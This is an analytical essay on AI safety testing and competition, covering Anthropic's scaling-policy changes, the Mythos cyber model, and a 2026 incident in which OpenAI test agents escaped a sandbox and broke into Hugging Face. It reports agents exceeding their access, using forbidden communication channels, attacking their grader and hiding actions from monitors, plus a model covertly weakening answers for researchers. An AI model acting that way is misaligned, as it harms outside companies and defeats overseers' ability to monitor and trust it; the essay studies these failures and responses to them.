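The two figures may not measure the same thing, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while "days" is what some individual testers got. Shorter testing also doesn't have to mean fewer tests. If each test takes an hour on one of a hundred machines, six months allows about 437,000 tests and a week allows 16,800. If no test fails, the rule of three would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 146,000 after six months, but only above 1 in 5,600 after a week. With 26 times as many machines, a company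 could run six months' worth of tests in a week.

Machines help less when testers don't yet know what to look for. TechBriefly relays that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. Evaluators have since learned much about where to look, and might find the same abilities faster today. But a new model can have new abilities, and a schedule of a few days leaves little time to think of attacks that last year's tests did not include.

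### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have tried to protect testing from this pressure by promising not to proceed without safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy for advanced AI in September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the protections each would require. If a model was about to gain one of these abilities before the required protections were ready, the company would pause.

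The policy also had an exception for competitors. The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model is available elsewhere without them, because attackers can switch to that model while honest customers lose a useful tool. The risk is that two companies with the same clause could each cite the other's weaker protections and lower their standards in turn.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the exception grew. They work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy.

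| Version | When rivals could change Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | When a rival had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections |
| February 2026 | Stronger protections now depend on rivals having them too, or on Anthropic having a clear lead |

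The February 2026 version no longer includes the pledge to pause, so news reports that Anthropic dropped it are correct. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in acting alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the pledge always had an exception, although Anthropic let many people believe it was binding.

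Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. One is when Anthropic has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and its own are worse. This is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model predicts, since a leader in that model takes only as much care as its lead allows. The policy does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race is most dangerous. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let the least careful companies set the pace, though it acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen.

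The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive work or a pause. The evidence was often vague enough to argue either way. When it explained the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

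Anthropic says the policy led to some safety work. To meet its own requirements, the company built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for material about chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on the full set of protections in May 2025. Although self-reported, this account is more specific than most claims about fear and testing because it includes a particular safeguard and a date.

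Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They think an honest statement of what Anthropic will do is better than a promise it would break, and they value its new public risk reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. They worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises without the reports, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

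In the February version, Anthropic also removed a reference to hacking, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Six weeks later, the company held back a model because of the model's hacking ability. The February text did not require this, so a written policy can understate a company's caution as well as overstate it.

### Was the worry about Mythos justified?

When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google so they could fix their software first. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

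A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had reacted more calmly than the public, and that some thought the broader response was overblown. But few people had access to Mythos Preview, so we would expect little harm in that month whether or not the model was dangerous.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at the model's abilities instead in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program and *exploiting* it, which means working out how to use the flaw to break in.

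To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside testing that rated a specialised version of GPT-5.5 as highly as Mythos Preview. Epoch attributes most of the confusion to some testers using an early version of Mythos Preview and to several tests being too easy to separate the best models.

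The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes the model as a step up in a field where AI was already improving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five reports for them, and only one described a real security flaw, which was minor.

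The worry was therefore reasonable, though parts of the public alarm went too far. A seven-month jump in the ability to break into computers justifies special care. The size of the jump also limits what caution could achieve, because other leading models would catch up by about November if the earlier trend held. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that nobody could keep such abilities from attackers any longer.

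### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public on June 9, so defenders in Project Glasswing had a nine-week head start.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (update of May 22, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws using Mythos. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla repaired 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. These fixes protect everyone who updates the browser.

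*Open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, did much worse. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, and much of the internet runs on it. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table gives the results in May and nearly five months into the programme. The later results are from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, for which Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

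| Open-source flaws | May 22 | Nearly five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Confirmed as fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last cell has two numbers because Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 fixes, while its summary page listed 421. On either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of the suspected flaws the model reported.

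The bottleneck was the human work of confirming each flaw, writing it up and designing a repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many flaws were also less serious than Claude had rated them. Among flaws rated by both, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put only 51.3% there.

As of May 22, Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 75 in just over six weeks. At that rate, fixing them all would take more than six years. Anthropic expected repairs to speed up because many reports were recent, but the work would still have outlasted any delay a company could plausibly accept. More money for maintainers might have protected more software than a few extra weeks of secrecy.

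Businesses did some of the repair work without Mythos. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code.

### What would have happened without the delay

No one can know what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been on open sale in April 2026. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, but the available record can't establish how many of them criminals would have found and used during those nine weeks. The number could be zero, or it could be several, with disastrous results.

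The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released without causing the catastrophe that some people feared from Mythos. This is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch found GPT-5.5 much weaker than Mythos at exploitation. Fable 5's release is no better a test of the risk of releasing Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 had safeguards and passed risky requests to a weaker model.

The comparison also depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. It might have released the model in April with very strict filters, and the public would have gained nine weeks of access and attackers perhaps very little. On May 22, though, the company wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It launched Fable 5 eighteen days later. Perhaps its engineers finished the safeguards in that time. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude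 Fable 5*, notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. Outsiders can't tell from the dates how much the safeguards or the filing influenced the decision to launch.

### What the safeguards took from users

Fable 5 sent many questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model and told the user when it did. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would block some harmless requests, and told Goldman that the company wanted to release the model as soon as it could. Strict filters can shorten a delay by giving most people the model at once, with some requests refused, rather than making everyone wait for a better filter.

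Under one restriction, Fable 5 secretly weakened its answers when users asked for help with advanced AI research, such as building systems to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. The average harm was tiny, but it fell almost entirely on researchers, and it gave all of them reason to doubt their results. A researcher who got a weakened answer might spend days working out why an experiment failed, when an open refusal would have let them switch to another tool.

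Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that it would hinder people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research. His objection is hard to answer because, if the danger is that AI will speed up AI development, a rule that slows only outsiders leaves much of the danger in place and widens the leader's advantage.

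Anthropic apologised within a day or so and made the restriction visible. It did not remove it.

The other filters took longer to improve. In September, Anthropic released updated models that would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI was limiting access to its own new model, Astra, in the same week. If Anthropic's updated filters still caught every dangerous request, at least 85% of the earlier interventions on medicine and biology had been unnecessary, but if they missed some, Anthropic had accepted more risk to please its customers. The percentages aren't enough to tell which happened, and without the number of interventions, we can't work out how many doctors or students lost help during those three months.

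Filters like these work only while the model runs on its maker's computers. A company that lets anyone download its model may instead have to limit what the model learns, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. If that lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, the model would fail twice as often but still pass most of the test. It would also be less useful to security staff checking their own systems, and an attacker with the missing material and enough computing power could train the model to regain the lost skill.

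## The 2026 test failures and the slowdown that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models obtained a limited amount of private data but injured nobody. OpenAI then paused some of its training, added monitoring and delayed a model. Few other cases let us compare how one AI company behaved before and after a serious scare.

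### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the attack that began on July 11. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel it was not supposed to use, and agents reaching the internet from tests that should have had no access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had broken into an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later.

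In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the early signs should have led to a faster response. The leaders who handled the July 5 alarm did not know that agents had been communicating with each other, or did not see why it mattered.

The company also took a week to notice the attack itself. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a concerned customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own models were responsible.

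OpenAI already had programs that flag signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

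### Too little fear or poor engineering?

Pachocki's explanation suggests too little fear. The company had monitoring software and knew how to use it, so anyone who thought this model might escape could easily have taken that precaution. Monitoring would not have spoiled the test either. Testers switch off some safeguards to see everything a model can do, but a program that only reads the model's reasoning doesn't limit what the model can do.

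Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who gave a different reason. The employee said that models under evaluation run on a separate system, which the company does not monitor by default. If so, the tests would have gone unmonitored unless somebody decided otherwise, even if nobody had misjudged the model. Both accounts could be true, since a company that expected trouble would have changed the default.

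OpenAI ran the test because it feared hacking. But it seems to have worried mainly about what a customer might do with a finished model, and much less about what an unfinished one might do during testing. The test then caused harm because the company had not applied the same fear to the test itself.

There is also a strong case for blaming poor engineering. The sandbox was connected to an internal service for downloading software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that this connection meant the sandbox was never truly sealed. She used to audit nuclear plant systems, which often have no physical link to the internet.

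The anonymous employee also said that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where engineers explained each case of damage and flights continued. The June 27 decision fits that pattern especially well, because staff investigated an anomaly, traced it to a test and let the test continue. But on-call staff may see many alarms that turn out to be harmless, and this one looks worse now that we know what followed.

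OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company improved those monitors after studying this attack, so the estimate is weaker evidence than it sounds. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff did not stop the run after receiving one on June 27.

More fear would probably have led to monitors on the tests, but the June responders still would not have known who had the authority to stop a run or which leaders to inform. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on both. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the reverse of the night before the Challenger launch, when the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to stop.

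### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

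That was very little time for the amount of evidence. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes well over a thousand long transcripts, too many for three people to read. The researchers relied heavily on an OpenAI model called Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They could not use the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened changed greatly during their last visit, when they received much fuller data, so further visits might have changed it again.

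The review also covered only June 26 to July 13, and it examined the agents' behaviour, not the staff's decisions. It can't explain why the team that saw the signs in late May did not alert more people. Nearly everything the public knows about that comes from OpenAI.

The company could have said less. According to Booth, California and New York require AI companies to disclose only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A before-and-after comparison of this kind therefore depends on companies choosing to publish what went wrong.

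Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its Mythos models had gained unauthorised access. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

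Four companies, including OpenAI, lost control of tests, which suggests a problem with how the industry runs them rather than carelessness at OpenAI alone. In these tests, strong models with reduced safeguards work in sandboxes that have some route to the outside. Too little fear could still be a cause, since all four companies may have underestimated their models for the same reasons.

### The pauses and when they ended

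OpenAI's first pause affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. A second pause followed in September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
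|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some advanced training for about two weeks |
| August 7 | Slowed development of its next model, Astra |
| August 18 | Announced stricter isolation and compulsory monitoring |
| August 28 | Restarted its large reinforcement learning run |
| September | Paused training of its most capable models after another incident |
| September 28 | Published draft guidelines for safety cases |
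| By September 29 | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Resumed training of its most capable models |
| November 16 | Announced a pilot programme for outside assessors |

*Path to Astra* dates the restart to August 28, two days after OpenAI wrote that its largest run remained on hold. That hold can't have begun in response to the attack before OpenAI discovered its own role on July 20, so it lasted less than six weeks. The September pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until October 23, three weeks after it restarted.

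The attack was only one reason for the slowdown. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the safeguards each model needs, required it to slow development until those safeguards were ready. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the government. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, but that model was already finished.

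OpenAI has given differing reasons for the new safeguards. The company told reporters on August 18 that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". At a briefing the same day, its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything it was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Perhaps the company had already planned some of the work and the attack made it more urgent. If so, part of the slowdown would have happened without the scare.

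The September incident is a better test of the scare's effect. One of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company contained it and paused training of its most capable models. About four months earlier, in late May, a team at the company had also seen agents with internet access they should not have had, but that time the company continued training.

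This is some of the strongest evidence that a scare can make an AI company more careful, but it doesn't show which fear was responsible. By September OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny, and a second attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Worry about those consequences would have led to the same pause. The two signs may also have differed in ways that the public accounts don't reveal.

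### What the monitoring takes

Unlike a pause, monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs. The new system checks every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at each step, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The company says monitoring adds an average of 20% to the computing used by the parts of training it affects.

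Work that used to take 100 units of computing now takes 120. With the same chips, the company can do about 83% as much of that work, and a 60-day run would take 72 days. The effect on the whole company is smaller, because serving customers and other research don't have the same overhead. If half of all computing were affected, the total would rise by 10%.

A growing company can also make up the difference by adding chips. If its chip supply quadrupled every year, as in Gan's model, that supply would grow by 20% in about seven weeks. Permanent monitoring at this level would then put the affected training about seven weeks behind schedule, and the delay would grow only if the overhead rose.

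Monitoring might even save time, because a company that discovers misbehaviour late has to stop, investigate and rebuild, as OpenAI did that summer. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether 20% is more or less than OpenAI would otherwise lose to further incidents.

### Whether the new safeguards worked

The September incident came after OpenAI had set stricter requirements and restarted its largest run, so the first round of changes left at least one gap. During the second pause, the company banned internet access in its most advanced training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building offline environments and using OpenAI's strongest models to attack them. This setup is much closer to the sealed system that Khlaaf had described in July.

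Those attacks uncovered previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defences, which the company says it has fixed. They also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, so some of OpenAI's sandbox testing also protected people with no connection to the company.

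There is less independent evidence that OpenAI's own systems became safe. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

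By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number came from a broad review of past behaviour that began after the attack, so, like the error counts in Edmondson's hospitals, it does not show that the agents' behaviour was getting worse.

### Asking for a way to slow down

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They worried mainly that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that nobody could understand or control the results.

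The signatories wanted the option to slow down, because competition makes each company and country reluctant to do so alone and the world has no good way to coordinate. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only if it were international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

The list includes Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Fear of AI was therefore common among people with power over research. But Pachocki's company was running a powerful model without monitors in the month the statement appeared. A person can worry about AI in general and still miss a particular danger, so broad concern among leaders is weak evidence that anyone has checked a given sandbox.

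OpenAI soon showed that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for not responding to the pause in August, because Anthropic had earlier called for a pause and had experienced security incidents too.

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In the September essay, Amodei says he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety work was not enough and that capabilities also had to advance more slowly. He gives two reasons.

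The first is that AI progress has been "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. He thinks this process, if left alone, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He describes the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted group that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but his argument depends on what a stronger group would do:

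1. Today's agents sometimes pursue a goal in ways nobody asked for.
2. Their abilities are growing quickly.
3. If their behaviour does not improve as fast, similar agents will do far more damage.
4. So companies should slow the growth in ability until safety work catches up.

He fears that within six to 12 months, such a group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That puts the date between March and September 2027, but the essay includes no calculation to support it.

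The third step of the argument is the most questionable, because behaviour can change along with ability. OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which suggests that fairly ordinary measures can help a great deal. But more training also made one behaviour worse, as Amodei fears. OpenAI found that severe unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

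His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
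- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not slow anything on its own. But if rivals trusted the evaluators, it could provide the kind of inspection that would let the teams in Tan's model wait for one another.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also supports pacing through government incentives and agreements between companies. It describes a brief "defender's window", in which new models can help people repair software before attackers have equally good tools. If that is right, delay has a security drawback as well as a benefit, and companies should try to give defenders access to new models while slowing the riskiest training.

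### Could a pause in 2023 have helped?

A well-known open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Amodei objects that nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time, because that year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about today's dangers to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers now have plenty of real misbehaviour to study in current models.

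The argument that safety research needs more capable AI is convincing for some kinds of research. In September, OpenAI found the holes in its sandboxes by having its strongest agents test them, which the agents of 2023 could not have done. Nobody could have studied how hundreds of agents influence one another before such agents existed.

But several of the failures in 2026 had little to do with the psychology of advanced models. A company could have used extra time in 2023 to build offline test environments, monitor every test by default and decide who may stop a run. Nuclear plants had isolated their systems long before that. Companies might not have done this work, though, because it seemed less urgent when models were weak. So the 2023 proposal may have failed less because the extra time had no use than because too few people feared these hazards enough to see how to use it.

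### Safety cases and embedded assessors

On September 12, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Before the evaluators arrived, OpenAI published a plan for examining its own training.

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says structured safety documents should be required before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The draft guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misbehaviour.

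This would move the check earlier than a pre-release test, which matters because the July attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of ability. A safety case can also repeat a company's mistakes. If OpenAI had written one in June, it might have stated that the sandbox was isolated and the model too weak to escape, and someone outside the company would have had to challenge both claims.

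Four outside organisations may now be able to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its own tests may have missed |
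| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the July attack. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will spend six weeks on site. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines, so it could find problems that OpenAI did not think to ask about.

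The assessors still have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

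The rules on publication are more generous, according to the Apollo terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

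These terms protect readers better than they protect staff. Aviation's reporting system removes pilots' names before the regulator sees anything, whereas an employee here may be unable to speak without the company knowing. Employees who had seen three colleagues lose their jobs in October, one after a dispute over his contact with METR, might reasonably say less. A few members of staff knew about the late-May warning and their leaders did not, so an assessor who could talk freely to employees would have had the best chance of hearing about it.

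Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right, because the pilot gives outsiders far more access than they had in August, but that access is not employee-like.

### Did progress slow?

The best models of late 2026 kept up with the earlier trend in ability, which we might not expect if the pauses had greatly slowed the industry. Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score.

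The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore short in practice. AP reported the delay on September 29 in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), and about seven weeks later Epoch had results for a newer version. Customers who wanted the best OpenAI model had to wait, but no one has published an estimate of the value they lost.

The index is too coarse to show the effect of such short pauses. At 14 points a year, stopping all progress for six weeks would lower the score by only about 1.6 points. OpenAI did not stop all progress, so the effect was probably smaller, and one improvement in training could easily hide it.

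Timing is another problem. A model released in November depends on earlier research, data and training, much of it from before the July attack. OpenAI held back some of its larger runs for future versions of Astra, so any loss of ability may not appear until 2027. If Amodei is right that AI was speeding up its own development, scores could also rise faster than before even though each pause slowed the increase somewhat.

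Computing shortages also make the effect of caution harder to measure. A company with too few chips may release a model late whether or not it is cautious, and outsiders who see only the delay can't tell why it happened. If a pause frees chips for customers or other experiments, the company loses less than the length of the pause suggests.

To measure the effect properly, we would need to compare OpenAI with a company that had the same models and chips but no scare. Anthropic is a poor comparison because it had incidents of its own, promised to admit outside evaluators and released models on a different schedule. OpenAI held the record before Fable 5.2 and was roughly level afterwards. The pauses could have erased its lead, but the two companies' releases often overtake each other.

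The evidence from revenue is no clearer. In December 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put the company's annual revenue rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. A delayed model could have contributed to the flat revenue, but so could competition from Anthropic, prices or customers' budgets. The training pauses had also ended by October 1, before most of the flat period.

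At that rate of revenue, the direct cost of investigating the attack was small. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing for it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and the higher figure is less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue. The engineers' time, the delayed research and the permanent monitoring must have cost far more. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but did not publish a total, so outsiders can't compare the cost of the slowdown with the harm it may have prevented.

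## How safety work is justified to the public, and what surveys show

OpenAI asked customers and investors to accept a slowdown without telling them what it cost. Companies that spend time and money on safety tests, and governments that require them, have to give people a reason to accept them. Defenders of safety work have given four reasons, each of which supports different tests: to prevent a catastrophe, to make products reliable, to earn the trust people need before they adopt AI, and to keep a country ahead of its rivals.

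### What each reason would have people test

In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who accepts this reason for safety work will want to know, while a model is still being trained, whether it could help make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Very rare failures matter too, so this reason can justify hundreds of thousands of test runs, though it gives hardly any reason to check a chatbot's tax advice.

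Product reliability is one justification for safety testing. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) cites the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose design got ahead of its safety, leading to changes in how manufacturers built cars. Salvaggio doubts that superintelligence is coming and thinks the greatest risk is misplaced faith in "extremely brittle systems". On this view, testers should try ordinary requests in realistic conditions and look for biased or false labels. For example, a trial on new patients might have exposed the fault in Epic's sepsis tool before hospitals relied on it.

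Governments often justify safety work by arguing that people won't use a technology they distrust. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that ministers from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, emphasised "trust and adoption" in a 2018 statement on AI. That is a reason to have outsiders run the tests and publish the results, and the public seems to agree. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that in a 2025 Gallup poll 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to.

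This reason has two weaknesses. It rewards reassuring results, so a company might choose easy tests. People may also adopt AI without trusting it. Gallup repeated its study with 3,152 adults in June 2026, and its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) describes a large rise in AI use over a year, while trust stayed low and barely changed.

The United States made protecting its national lead part of its official case for AI testing in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's new tasks included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Worry about rivals is a reason to test whether spies could steal a model or hackers could use it to attack power stations, but people can also use it as an excuse to stop testing when a rival gets close.

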